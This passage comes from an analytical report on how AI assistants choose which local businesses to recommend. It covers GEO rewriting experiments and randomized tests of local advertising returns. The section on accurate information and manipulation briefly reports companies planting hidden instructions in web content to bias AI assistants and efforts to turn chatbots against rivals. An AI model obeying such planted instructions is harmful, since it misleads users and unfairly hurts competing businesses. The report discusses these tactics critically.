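In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the models a list of 100 real venues and told them to choose ten. Each model answered for 320 different customers, but on average it never chose 41.5% of the venues. All five models left out the same 18.8%, about nine times the share expected by chance. A better listing may therefore not be enough for some businesses, because the models kept leaving out the same venues even when they were given every name.

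### Well-known places have the advantage

Across these audits, the number of reviews matters more than the star rating. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, the typical restaurant had 357 Google reviews and 4.42 stars. The restaurants the model recommended with search on had 2.9 times as many reviews but only about a tenth of a star more. Chen and colleagues found in Yelp data that review count was linked to being recommended about 14 times as strongly as rating was. So a salon with 900 reviews and 4.5 stars may well be named ahead of one with 40 reviews and 4.9 stars.

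Google Maps already favored popular restaurants. Those it returned for general searches had 4.8 times the typical number of reviews, so the assistant in Ibrahim and Zaki's test favored popular restaurants somewhat less than Google did.

Pitenin's study covers other things an owner can influence. He estimated how each feature of a venue changed its odds of being recommended, holding the others constant. Having a website multiplied the odds by 1.92, and listing a price by 1.54. A rise of one standard deviation in the number of reviews, measured on a logarithmic scale, multiplied them by 1.64, and a similar rise in mentions elsewhere on the web by 1.44. The star rating had no detectable effect on whether a venue was recommended, but a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of being named first by 1.17.

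By Murphy's count, only 40% of local businesses have their own website. A basic site with prices might help the rest get recommended, but the evidence doesn't establish that it would. Busy, well-run places tend to have websites, up-to-date prices and lots of reviews, and an assistant might have found them anyway. Only an experiment that changes one of these things can show whether it leads assistants to recommend a business.

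SOCi's figures hardly support its argument that assistants use ratings to filter out weaker businesses. The locations ChatGPT recommended averaged 4.3 stars, barely above the 4.2 average on Google for all locations in the index, and those Gemini recommended averaged 3.9.

Assistants can pick for quality when they have a good source. When Ibrahim and Zaki's model searched for nursing homes, 88% of its answers cited a government site, usually Medicare's official ratings. The homes it named averaged 4.44 stars out of five, compared with 2.88 for all homes in those areas. Nail salons have no official rating, so an assistant looking for a salon has to rely on reviews and what salons write about themselves.

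### Chains and independents

Independent owners might also worry that AI assistants favor chains, and the strongest evidence for that comes from shopping. Dasilva (2026), in *Lightspeed Commerce CEO*, describes a study of 460,000 shopping answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI products. The research company Vaer AI ran the study in partnership with Lightspeed Commerce, which sells checkout software to shops and restaurants and is unrelated to Pie's investor, Lightspeed Venture Partners. Dasilva is Lightspeed Commerce's chief executive and wants to win independent retailers as customers.

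Large and small retailers each supplied about 38% of the sources that the assistants cited, but large chains got 52% of the top recommendations and small businesses got 20%. When asked for office supplies in New York, for example, ChatGPT cited three local shops but recommended Staples first. The gap grew as shoppers became more specific, with small retailers' share of top recommendations falling from about 30% for general browsing to 10% for a particular branded product. Adding the word "independent" to the question more than doubled the share of small and local retailers.

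For restaurants, the evidence points the other way. Chen and colleagues simulated what would happen if a tenth of dining decisions followed the models' recommendations. Independent restaurants gained an average of about $14,300 a year each, while each McDonald's lost about $42,400. The estimated losses are probably too high, because the simulation takes that tenth from every kind of visit, and few people ask a chatbot before going to a drive-through. But the shift away from large companies matches what Ibrahim and Zaki found for financial advisers, where turning on search cut the share of recommended firms with more than 100 employees from 55% to 13%.

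The difference is most likely due to what people are shopping for. A chain store is a sensible suggestion for someone who wants a specific stapler, because it probably has it in stock. Someone who asks for the best place to eat or get her nails done wants a judgment, and people rarely write articles praising the nearest branch of a fast-food chain. A salon is much more like a restaurant than like Staples, so an independent owner probably has more to fear from a popular independent nearby than from a chain.

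### The same question gets different answers

When an assistant answers the same question twice, some of the names change. Pitenin measured the overlap by dividing the number of venues that two answers share by the total number of distinct venues across them. Two lists of six with three names in common score 3 out of 9, or 0.33. For identical questions, the average was 0.45 for Gemini, 0.40 for Perplexity, 0.29 for ChatGPT and 0.22 for Claude. When he repeated some of the questions two weeks later, the answers differed about as much as they had within the same week, so the variation was mostly chance, with no sign of a trend.

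This makes a quick check unreliable. Suppose the salon owner asks ChatGPT 20 times for the best nail salon in her neighborhood, and it names hers in six answers, or 30%. The share she would see over many thousands of runs could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

That range is a 95% interval, calculated by the Wilson method, which Ibrahim and Zaki also use. It includes every true rate p for which a result of 30% would be within 1.96 standard errors of p. For 20 runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/20). If p is 14.5%, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 15.5 points, just enough to reach 30%. The same calculation for rates above 30% gives the upper limit of 52%.

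Suppose she pays for a visibility service, and a month later ChatGPT names her in ten runs out of 20. A dashboard would show a jump from 30% to 50%, but two sets of 20 runs would differ by at least that much about one time in four even if nothing had changed. With 200 runs, a result of 30% would narrow the range to between 24% and 37%, which is precise enough to detect a jump of that size. A salon that appears in none of 20 answers could also still have a true rate as high as 16%.

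Repeating one question 200 times would give the owner a precise answer, but only about that question. When Pitenin reworded his questions without changing their meaning, the overlap fell from 0.40 to 0.19 on Perplexity and from 0.45 to 0.30 on Gemini. Answers also depend on who is asking. Chen and colleagues tested models on the same lists of restaurants for customers with different incomes, and the typical bill at the places recommended to the highest-income customers was more than twice that at the places recommended to the lowest-income ones. The owner would learn more from asking 20 different questions ten times each, phrased the way her clients talk, than from asking her favorite question 200 times.

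She would also have to decide which assistant to check. In Pitenin's study, only eight venues appeared in all four assistants' lists of the 20 most recommended, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others. ChatGPT is the obvious place to start, since it accounted for nine in ten of the AI calls in CallRail's records. A salon that rose only on Claude probably wouldn't notice a difference in its bookings.

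## Experiments on changing what AI search recommends

Since 2023, researchers have published dozens of studies on influencing what AI search cites and recommends, nearly all about web pages and product descriptions. Rewriting a page can change how an assistant uses it once the assistant is reading it, but there is much less evidence that rewriting helps the assistant find the page. There appears to be no experiment in which researchers changed a real local business's listing or reviews and checked whether assistants then recommended it more, though marketing agencies may have run their own.

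### The paper that named GEO

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *GEO*. They collected 10,000 questions and the top five Google results for each, then had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write answers from those pages. For the 1,000 questions set aside for testing, they picked one of the five pages at random, had an AI rewrite it and generated the answer again.

The researchers tried nine ways of rewriting a web page. Three added quotations, statistics or references. Five changed the style, for instance by making the text simpler or more authoritative, and one stuffed the page with keywords, an old SEO trick.

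The main measure of visibility is the share of an answer's words drawn from a page, with earlier sentences counting for more. In a five-sentence answer from five sources, the last sentence counts about 45% as much as the first. Pages averaged a 19.3% share before any rewriting. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2% and adding statistics to 25.2%, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%.

The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is the source of the claim that GEO increases visibility by "up to 40%". It doesn't mean that 40% more answers mention the page or that 40% more customers come in. Every page in the test was already one of the five given to the model. A salon's page in the same position would already have been chosen over nearly every other page on the web, and the rewrite would only get it a few more words in the answer.

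The researchers also tested Perplexity, where the best rewrite increased the share by about a fifth. But they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them either.

### Search position matters more than wording

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar rewrites on more than 16,000 documents and got much weaker results. In its shopping tests, a model read up to ten product descriptions and recommended the best five. The researchers counted how many places rewriting a description moved it up in the answer.

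Researchers tried nine methods on six kinds of content. Only three of the 54 combinations produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, all for retail products or video games. None of the methods worked with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding statistics, one of the best methods in the 2023 paper, moved web pages down by about half a place.

Part of the disagreement comes from the use of different measures, since a page can supply more of an answer's words without moving up the list. For a salon, position in the list is probably more relevant, because a customer choosing from three names cares little about how many words each one gets.

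The best rewrite, which put a short summary at the top of the description, moved retail products up an average of 0.36 places in the model's ranking. Moving an unchanged description to first in the list that the model read raised the product 2.77 places. That is a strong argument for ordinary SEO, but owners can't guarantee first place, and moving a description to third raised the product only 0.67 places.

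Both models date from 2024, so the exact figures are out of date. However, order still matters in tests on newer assistants.

### Being found, cited and recommended

A change to a page can have different effects on whether an AI assistant's search retrieves the page, whether the answer cites it, and whether the answer recommends the business. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), most GEO research keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed, so it doesn't measure the effect on retrieval.

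Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies published up to July 2026. He found good evidence that changing a page can affect its citation once an assistant has retrieved it, but no technique with a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether assistants find the page.

He breaks the chance of a citation into three parts:

P(cited) = P(assistant searches) × P(page retrieved, if it searches) × P(page cited, if retrieved)

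*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) tested whether rewriting pages that ChatGPT had retrieved but not cited would get them cited. ChatGPT, when told to fetch the rewritten pages, cited them 48% of the time, compared with 39% for the originals. The test used only 160 questions, so some of that gap could be chance.

Suppose an assistant searches for half of its answers, retrieves a salon's page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page 39% of the times it retrieves it. The page then appears in about 2% of all answers. Rewording the page to raise the citation rate to 48% would increase that to 2.4%. But if the new wording also cuts retrieval from 10% to 8%, the page appears in 1.9% of answers, about the same as before the change.

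Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, found that rewriting a page's main text can make AI search less likely to find and cite it. They built a search system with 171,003 web pages, rewrote pages in ten ways and ran 2,700 questions through every step. Rewriting the main text reduced the share of pages in the top 20 search results by 9% on average. It cut the share that reached the final ten, which the model reads, by 16%, and citations by 6%.

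The 16% figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the pages. All were already in the final ten, so they could only drop out, and some were bound to. Even a harmless change could easily push a page from tenth place to eleventh. The 9% fall also depends on the search method. The main system looked for matching words, and some rewrites replaced common words with obscure ones, such as "somnolence" for "sleeping". With a search that compares meanings, the loss was only 2%.

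Editing titles, headings, page summaries and the hidden data that search engines read worked better, raising presence in the top 20 by 22%. The researchers then designed a method for all the stages, which puts key facts in those fields and the main point at the start of the text. It increased the citation rate from 50% to 58%. A salon, for example, might title its page "Gel manicures, open Sundays" instead of "Welcome to our salon". This is sensible advice that decent SEO agencies gave long before ChatGPT.

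GEO agencies often recommend adding question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes and author details, but there is less evidence for this advice. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) compared pages within the same website and found that page properties explained only 2.8% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited them. In a controlled test, *CITECHOICE* (2026) compared plain prose with the same material formatted with headings and lists or tables, and the format made a difference of about 4.6 percentage points. An owner with an hour to spare could reasonably reformat her services page, but the benefit would probably be small.

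Being cited by or known to the model also doesn't guarantee a recommendation. Martinez describes a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognized 99.4% of the products when asked about them by name, but mentioned them only 3.3% of the time when asked for products of that type. So a salon owner who asks ChatGPT about her own salon and gets a nice description learns very little about whether it will mention the salon to people who don't already know it.

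### Tests on live assistants

The most recent experiment appears in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers invented 80 brands and put six versions of one product from each brand on a public website. All six had identical specifications, but one had the original text and the other five had text rewritten by different methods. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank the six pages.

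The best method by far was CORE, which repeatedly revises text according to how AI models rank it. Its version came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with the 17% expected by chance. The original came first for 10% or fewer on all three, so wording clearly affects what current assistants recommend. CORE had used ChatGPT's own rankings to improve some of its texts, which inflates the ChatGPT result, but it did nearly as well on Grok and Gemini, whose rankings it hadn't used.

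There are reasons not to expect the same results for a salon. The researchers gave the assistants the web addresses, so the test skipped the first stage. When ChatGPT got only a brand's main page and had to open the product pages from there, CORE's share of first places fell to 46%. All five methods also rewrote each product's seven customer reviews, which a salon can't honestly do.

The results varied between assistants too. Any two of the three agreed on the best version for only 49% to 66% of brands. Claude, which received the text directly, put CORE's version first 2.6% of the time and preferred the original. A salon could gain on ChatGPT and lose on Claude, but it would usually benefit overall because so few calls come from Claude.

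Page order still mattered. On ChatGPT, CORE came first for 94% of brands when its page was first in the list and 74% when it was last. On Gemini, with equal prices, CORE won 83% of the time in shuffled order but less than 30% in each of two fixed orders, one of which put it first. Something besides the order probably changed between those runs.

*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) compared two versions of ChatGPT and found that they weighted signals such as search rank differently. It recommends retesting GEO methods whenever the model changes. At the pace of model updates in 2026, a vendor would have to retest often.

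Very few studies have measured the effect on visitor numbers. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) used visitor records from Glasp, a website for highlighting and sharing text, which had optimized hundreds of thousands of question-and-answer pages about YouTube videos. Visits from ChatGPT grew to 5.7 times their earlier level, but visits to pages that Glasp hadn't changed also grew, to 3.5 times their earlier level, because more people were using ChatGPT.

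After allowing for this, the study estimated that optimization multiplied visits by 1.82, with a 95% interval from 1.31 to 2.54. A stricter check repeated the analysis with false start dates and gave a p-value of 0.16, so an effect of that size could still be due to chance. The result is promising for a site with a very large number of pages.

### What carries over to a salon

Most of the information an assistant can find about a nail salon is in listings and reviews, and the salon's website may have only a few hundred words to rewrite. Two experiments come closer to that situation, though both used invented businesses.

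Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked twelve models to choose among five hotels, each described on a short card. They varied the details at random to measure how each one affected the models' choices. A hotel's average chance of being chosen was 20%. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, did the same with family doctors and seven mostly small models.

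| Change on the card | Effect on the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hotel: highest rating instead of lowest | +31.6 |
| Hotel: high price instead of low | −30.0 |
| Hotel: environmental certificate | +11.6 |
| Hotel: many reviews instead of few | +8.3 |
| Hotel: management replies to reviews | +0.1 |
| Doctor: rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 |
| Doctor: fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 |

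Ratings mattered far more than review counts in these experiments, the opposite of what audits of real restaurants found. Ratings probably mattered less in the audits because most real restaurants are within a few tenths of a star of each other, while the experiments used a gap of 0.8 stars. The audits also covered whether a restaurant got onto the list at all, and a place with 900 reviews is easier to find. A salon probably needs a lot of reviews to be considered and a good rating to be picked.

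Pie can't do much about a nail salon's rating, which depends on the quality of its manicures. Marketing agencies commonly advise owners to reply to reviews, but replying made no difference to what the models recommended. Owners may still have good reason to reply, because customers read the replies too.

In Pitenin's study of cafés and restaurants in Bali, venues that listed prices had better odds of being recommended. But if assistants penalize high prices at other businesses as heavily as they did at the hotels, a salon that charges $90 for a manicure may gain less from publishing its prices than one that charges $40.

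Being listed first helped a hotel about as much as charging $12 less per night. This fits the results for web pages, and it suggests that a salon's position on Google or Yelp affects its chances of being recommended even after an assistant has found it.

Neither experiment tested correcting and completing listings, which is what Pie most plainly does. There is some indirect evidence that this helps. When Chen and colleagues gave models lists of real restaurants, invented names almost disappeared from the answers, so models do use good local data when they have it. A salon with a complete listing, current hours and 400 reviews has much less to gain from this than one whose listing is wrong.

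Pie is well placed to run the missing experiment. It could switch on AI Search right away for new customers in half of the towns it serves and a month later in the rest. During that month, it could ask assistants the same questions about both groups. It should assign whole towns because a client with the service may gain at the expense of a local competitor without it, which would exaggerate the difference. If assistants named 5% of the salons without the service and 8% of those with it, the difference would be unlikely to be chance, given 1,000 salons in each group spread over enough towns.

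### When the shop next door optimizes too

If 15 repair shops serve one neighborhood and each AI answer names three of them, the average shop has a 20% chance of being named. That average stays the same however many shops optimize, because each answer still names only three.

Optimizing can still change which shops an answer names. The table assumes that an answer's three names are picked one at a time, and that an optimized shop is twice as likely as an unoptimized one to be picked each time. The doubling is illustrative, and larger than most of the measured effects.

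| Shops that optimize | Chance for each of them | Chance for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% |
| 1 | 35% | 19% |
| 5 | 29% | 15% |
| 10 | 24% | 12% |
| 14 | 21% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | – |

The first shop to optimize does very well. Once all 15 have optimized, each is back where it started but is now paying for the service. A shop that then stopped paying would drop to 11%, so its owner may sensibly keep the service even though the shops as a group gain nothing from it.

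Puerto and colleagues saw the same pattern when they let between one and ten competing products use a rewrite, with the average gain shrinking towards zero as more joined in. But the effects can be uneven. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five pages, the page ranked fifth on Google gained 115% in visibility and the top-ranked page lost 30%. So even if every shop optimizes, a little-known one may gain visibility while the local favorite loses it.

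This gives a vendor like Pie a conflict of interest. If it serves five of the 15 shops, each has a 29% chance in this example. Signing up the other ten would triple its fee income but return each of the first five to a 20% chance. Any lessons it learned from the early customers would help their rivals catch up.

A vendor can reduce the conflict by limiting how many competing shops it takes in an area, as some agencies do, or by making its clients easier to tell apart. If one shop's listing includes hybrid repairs and another's includes Saturday hours, each can appear in answers to different questions, and drivers get better recommendations. An owner thinking of signing up should ask how many nearby competitors are already clients.

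### Accurate information and manipulation

The competition also gives businesses a reason to cheat. In January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that firms were paying large sums for favorable mentions by chatbots. The Journal described current AIs as "shallow readers of the internet" whose responses people can manipulate, according to FloorDaily's *Search Engines Favor GEO over SEO* (2026). Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the Journal that some topics are easier to influence than others, according to MediaPost's *How much can your brand manipulate ChatGPT results*. A neighborhood salon may well be one of the easier topics, because much of what an assistant finds about it can come from a single page.

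Much of this work is harmless. The Star's *Chatbots are the new influencers brands must woo* (2026) describes companies supplying chatbots with lots of specific information, as Pie does when it adds services and opening hours to a listing.

Other companies go further and use hidden instructions to make AI assistants favor them. Microsoft security researchers, quoted in Pixel Envy's *A.I. Responses Under the Influence of Marketers*, found 31 companies in 14 industries doing this. Stokel-Walker's *Companies are getting AI chatbots to smear their competitors* reports on attempts to turn chatbots against rival firms. In one experiment that Martinez describes, manipulation raised the recommendation rate of a made-up camera from 34% to 59%.

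Martinez proposes four tests for telling honest optimization from manipulation. The facts must stay true, and any statistics, reviews and references must be genuine. The text must inform readers without giving the model hidden commands. The business must be open about its commercial interest and treat competitors fairly.

Automatic rewriting can fail the second test even when no one means to deceive. Kong and colleagues checked the numbers in their rewritten descriptions against the product specifications. A method that adds statistics inserted unsupported figures, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention", in all 80 of its descriptions. The other four methods did so in six of 320. If a vendor's AI writes that 95% of a salon's clients come back, the owner needs to know where the number came from, since it appears under her name.

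Businesses will be most tempted to manipulate their reviews, because a higher rating had a large effect in the hotel and doctor experiments. The Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews, which took effect in October 2024, bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including ones generated by AI. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive. Businesses that knowingly break the rule can face civil penalties.

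Google prohibits fake reviews and rewards for reviews on Maps, but it lets businesses ask customers for honest reviews. Yelp tells businesses not to ask for reviews at all, so a vendor that texts review links to every client's customers can send them to Google but not to Yelp. Google's search policies also forbid hidden text and mass-produced pages made to manipulate rankings.

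## Experiments on paid local advertising

Advertising gives a salon more control over where its name appears than optimizing for AI assistants does, because the salon pays for the position. The evidence for advertising is also better. Researchers have run randomized tests of online ads with thousands of businesses and found that ads can bring in new customers, though sometimes far fewer than ordinary ad reports suggest.

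### How Growth's ads reach customers

When someone searches Google for a nearby nail salon, Google runs an auction among the salons that want to advertise to her. According to PPC Land's *Google increases local pack ads by 733% in three months* (2026), the order of the ads depends on the bids, a quality score, and how much Google expects extras such as an address or phone number to help, so the highest bid doesn't always win. A salon can bid more for people who are close by. It can't buy space on Google Maps alone, so some of what Growth spends on "Google Maps" probably goes to ads on the ordinary results page.

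According to Google's *About Local Ads*, a business usually pays when someone clicks to call, get directions, visit its website or open its Business Profile. If the same person does two of these things, the business pays for only one click, and swiping through the photos is free. Google charges for the tap on the call button, so the business presumably pays even if nobody picks up. In one type of campaign, Google also charges per thousand views of a branded pin on the map. Local Services Ads, a separate Google product common in trades such as plumbing, charge for each lead, according to a study by the marketing agency WebFX published on KEYT.

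Yelp also shows ads to people who are searching. In 2015, the year of the main experiment on its ads, it charged a flat $400 a month and put a single ad above the results. Nextdoor differs more, because many of its users are reading their neighbors' posts, not looking for a salon. According to Audible's description of Ali's podcast interview, someone searching Google Maps for "boutique near me" is worth ten times as much as someone scrolling social media. If that applies to Nextdoor, its ads need to be much cheaper than search ads to be worth buying. PPC Land reports that automated bidding cut Nextdoor's cost per click by 75% in a UK trial, but cheaper clicks may come from less interested people.

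Software can pick the keywords, write the ad text, set the bids and move the budget between ads. The platforms already automate much of this themselves. Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues (2023), in *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising*, describe how it works on Facebook and Instagram. The owner sets a budget, and the system bids for her until the money runs out. For each ad that could go to a particular person, it calculates:

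Total value = bid × predicted chance that the person acts + quality score

The ad with the highest total wins, and the advertiser pays only the minimum needed to win. The system therefore favors people who are likely to buy, including those who would have bought without seeing an ad. Pie risks favoring the same people when it shifts money between ads.

Ali's advice to spend no more than about $15 a day makes sense in these auctions. Only so many people near a salon look for a manicure on a given day, and once the ads have reached most of them, extra money buys more expensive clicks or reaches people farther away. If the first $15 a day brings in $40 of gross profit and the next $15 brings in $10, an owner who spends $30 makes $20 a day after paying for the ads, but she would make $25 if she stopped at $15. The best limit depends on how many people search nearby and what a customer is worth,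 so a busy city repair shop could probably spend more.

### More ads in Google's local pack

Google rarely put ads in the local pack until late 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Vastly Increases Local Pack Ads Placement* (2026) reproduces figures that Joy Hawkins, a local search consultant, posted on February 2, 2026. The figures come from the tracking company Places Scout and cover 1,200 mobile ranking reports. Through October 2025, ads appeared in the local pack for under 3% of tracked keywords. The share rose to 6.48% in November, 14.02% in December and 21.99% in January 2026.

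These figures count keywords, so the share of actual searches that show an ad could be higher or lower. Still, an increase that large in three months matters to a salon that used to appear near the top for free. An ad above its listing will take some of its clicks, which gives the owner a reason to advertise too. But if she pays for clicks she used to get for nothing, her ad dashboard will show many customers while her sales barely change.

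### Free advertising for 7,209 restaurants

The best evidence on local ads comes from *Which Firms Gain from Digital Advertising?* (Dai, Kim and Luca, 2023). The researchers took 18,294 US restaurants that weren't advertising on Yelp and randomly chose 7,209 to get Yelp's standard ad package free from August to October 2015. Yelp provided the data and engineering help. Random selection avoids the usual problem that owners who buy ads differ from those who don't.

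| Outcome | Change while the ads ran | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the restaurant's Yelp page | +18.8% | 17.7% to 19.9% |
| Map views | +13.8% | 12.4% to 15.1% |
| Clicks to the restaurant's website | +6.8% | 4.5% to 9.1% |
| Calls from mobile phones | +6.5% | 5.2% to 7.9% |
| New reviews | +5.0% | 3.1% to 6.9% |
| Takeout orders through Yelp | +1.5% | −1.5% to 4.7% |
| Reservations through Yelp | −15.7% | −40.3% to 8.1% |

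The ads clearly brought more people to the restaurants' pages, and the extra reviews suggest that some of them went on to eat there. The evidence is weakest for sales. Only 306 restaurants had data on reservations, which is too few to conclude much from. Data on orders came from 5,867 restaurants, and the effect on orders could have been anything from a slight fall to a rise of nearly 5%.

The researchers estimated that visitors from ads were 46% less likely than other visitors to call, look at the map or click through to the restaurant's website. An ad seller that reports only page views would therefore make its ads look much better than one that reports calls. The gains in views and calls disappeared as soon as the ads stopped.

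Free traffic to the restaurants' pages hardly changed, so the paid visits were mostly additional. One reason is that Yelp didn't show a restaurant's ad if the restaurant was already among the top three free results. A salon that ranks first in Google's local pack and also advertises there could lose more of its free clicks to its own ad.

Independent restaurants gained about twice as many page views as national chains. Restaurants with four stars gained about three times as many leads (calls, map views and website clicks) as those with three or fewer. The busiest tenth on Yelp gained nearly five times as many leads as the quietest quarter. These comparisons count leads, so a popular restaurant may have gained more leads but a smaller percentage increase. The number matters more to an owner paying a flat $400. Yelp ads would probably do more for a well-reviewed independent salon than for a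 poorly reviewed one.

Dai and colleagues also roughly estimated the profit from advertising. In data from 835 restaurants in Washington state, 10% more page views was associated with about 3.3% more revenue. They applied this to the 18.8% rise in views and reduced the result because visitors who came through ads were less interested, which gave a sales increase of 3.36%. A typical restaurant with $96,000 in quarterly sales would gain about $3,226 in sales. At a 70% profit margin on extra sales, that is $2,258 in profit before subtracting the $1,200 cost of three months of ads, a return on investment of 88%.

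That estimate is probably too optimistic. Restaurants often get more page views because they are having a good quarter, so views and revenue can rise together without one causing the other. The 70% margin subtracts the cost of food but not of any extra staff. If sales rose by only 1.5%, as takeout orders did, a restaurant that spent $1,200 on advertising would gain $1,440 in sales, and its margin on those sales would not cover the advertising. Even the researchers' estimate amounts to $2.70 in new sales per dollar of advertising, far below the 10x and 15x that Tekmetric and MoeGo have reported without control groups.

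The restaurants in the test also faced little competition. Few others were advertising in 2015, and in Washington the researchers gave ads to only a fifth of the sample so that the advertised restaurants wouldn't crowd each other out. When several salons on a street want the top spot, they bid up its price.

### Paying for customers who were coming anyway

Regular customers can make search ads look much more effective than they are. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports experiments in which eBay stopped some of its search ads, partly by turning them off in some areas and leaving them on in others. Ads on searches that included eBay's name had no measurable short-term benefit. Other ads influenced new and infrequent shoppers, but most of the money went on regular customers whose purchases the ads didn't change, so the average return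 was negative. The returns measured in the experiments were a fraction of the estimates made without them.

A nail salon that few people have heard of has more to gain from advertising than eBay, which nearly everyone in the US has heard of. Dai and colleagues note that a similar experiment for the car-shopping site Edmunds.com had very different results from eBay's. They also cite an analysis of 15 experiments with Google search ads by 13 US retailers. On average, the ads increased sales, but not by enough to be profitable.

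An owner should still ask how much of her budget goes to ads on searches for her own salon's name. She may have to pay for some of these ads if a rival is bidding on her name. Pie's software chooses competitors to target, so the rival could be another Pie client.

Tadelis and colleagues ran the largest recent test, on Facebook and Instagram in April 2022. It covered more than 200,000 US advertisers running campaigns to increase online sales. For each advertiser, the researchers set aside 5% of the target audience, with its share of the budget, and blocked the ads for a randomly chosen tenth of those people. They compared the two groups and found that each dollar of advertising produced $3.31 in revenue and each additional customer cost about $55.

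The advertisers were mostly much smaller than eBay, and the bidding was often automated, so the result is encouraging for a service like Growth. But the $3.31 covers only purchases on the advertisers' own websites, mostly by people who had been scrolling through a feed. Counting in-store sales would make the ads look better for businesses that sell both online and in stores. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms.

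More experienced advertisers got higher returns, but only if they kept updating their campaigns. Pie's software could do that updating for a salon owner, but the experiment doesn't establish that this would help, because advertisers who manage their campaigns closely may also have better products and websites.

### From a 10x return to 2.2x

The incremental return on advertising counts only the sales that the ads added:

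Incremental return = (sales with ads − sales in a comparable group without ads) ÷ ad spend

Suppose a repair shop spends $450 a month on ads, and the ad dashboard attributes $4,500 in monthly sales to them, a return of 10x. A comparison with similar shops that didn't advertise shows that only $1,000 of those sales were new. The incremental return is $1,000 ÷ $450, or 2.2x. The dashboard's count may be correct, but most of the customers in it would have come in without the ads.

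If half of each sale is profit, the shop keeps $500 of the $1,000, or $50 after paying for the ads. A $99 monthly subscription, MoeGo's price for its ads service, would turn that into a loss of $49. To cover both costs, the shop would need an incremental return of at least 2.4x.

One month's sales can understate the value of the ads if new customers come back. If $1,000 in new sales comes from 20 nail clients who spend $50 each, and five of them return every month, the salon gets another $250 a month in sales without buying more ads. After a few months, those repeat visits could cover the subscription.

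### How many shops a test needs

Sales differ so much between shops, for reasons unrelated to advertising, that a test needs a large number of them to detect an extra $1,000 a month. The usual formula for the number in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If monthly sales vary between shops with a standard deviation of $10,000, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 10², or about 1,570 shops with ads and 1,570 without.

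Even that test would only distinguish an effect of $1,000 from no effect. At a 50% margin, the shop in the example breaks even at $900 in new sales, so a test of whether the ads make money has to detect the $100 difference between $900 and $1,000. That takes 100 times as many shops, or about 157,000 in each group.

Large companies have the same difficulty. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzed 25 experiments with major US retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the typical 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign that lost half its cost could look the same as one that made a healthy profit.

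*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013 draft) analyzes a typical retail ad campaign. Average sales were $7 a person, with a standard deviation of $75, and the ads had to raise sales by $0.35 a person to earn a 25% return. An experiment with 2 million people would usually detect that increase, but one with 200,000 would fail to detect it 74% of the time.

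Relying on a dashboard instead of an experiment is worse. In another of the draft's examples, an ad costs half a cent to show and a sale brings $30 in profit, so the ad breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the people who see the ad were already one percentage point more likely to buy than people who don't, that difference is 60 times the effect the ad needs to break even. Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms, whose ads can make a larger difference relative to their normal sales.

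### Cheaper tests

Pie could test far fewer shops if it accounted for each shop's past sales. A salon that sold $40,000 last month will probably sell about that much this month, so the test can compare each shop's sales with what was expected, which removes most of the differences between shops. In the Yelp experiment, accounting for each restaurant's earlier page views cut the margin of error to about a quarter of its size. If past sales helped as much, Pie would need about 100 shops in each group instead of 1,570. Shop sales may be less steady than page views, but Pie has thousands of customers and access to their checkout data, so it could manage even several hundred shops.

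The test would still need a group without ads. An owner who only compares her sales before and after can easily draw the wrong conclusion, because Google may have changed its results page in the meantime. Whitespark's *20 local developments you need to know about from Q1 2026* (2026) describes AI-generated local packs, which appeared for about 8% of tracked keywords on phones. They usually show two businesses instead of three and have no phone numbers to tap. According to Hawkins, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Local Pack Leading To Huge Drops In Visibility*, they reduce traffic to Business Profiles while increasing clicks on ads. An owner could therefore see more ad clicks and fewer calls for reasons unrelated to how well Pie ran her campaign.

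Pie could also switch ads on in some towns and off in others, as eBay did by area. This doesn't require tracking individual customers, and it counts people who saw an ad and walked in. Because towns differ in size and weather, the test would need many towns, chosen at random.

An owner with one location can test ads by turning them on and off, but her total sales vary too much to show the effect clearly. If ads add $250 to her weekly sales, which normally vary with a standard deviation of $1,000, then by the same formula she would need about 251 weeks with ads and 251 without, or nearly ten years. Moxie, the franchisee with 65 Supercuts salons, could collect roughly that much data in eight weeks by running ads for half its salons in the first four weeks and for the other half in the next four. Shorter periods might understate the effect of the ads, since a new campaign takes time to reach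 the right people.

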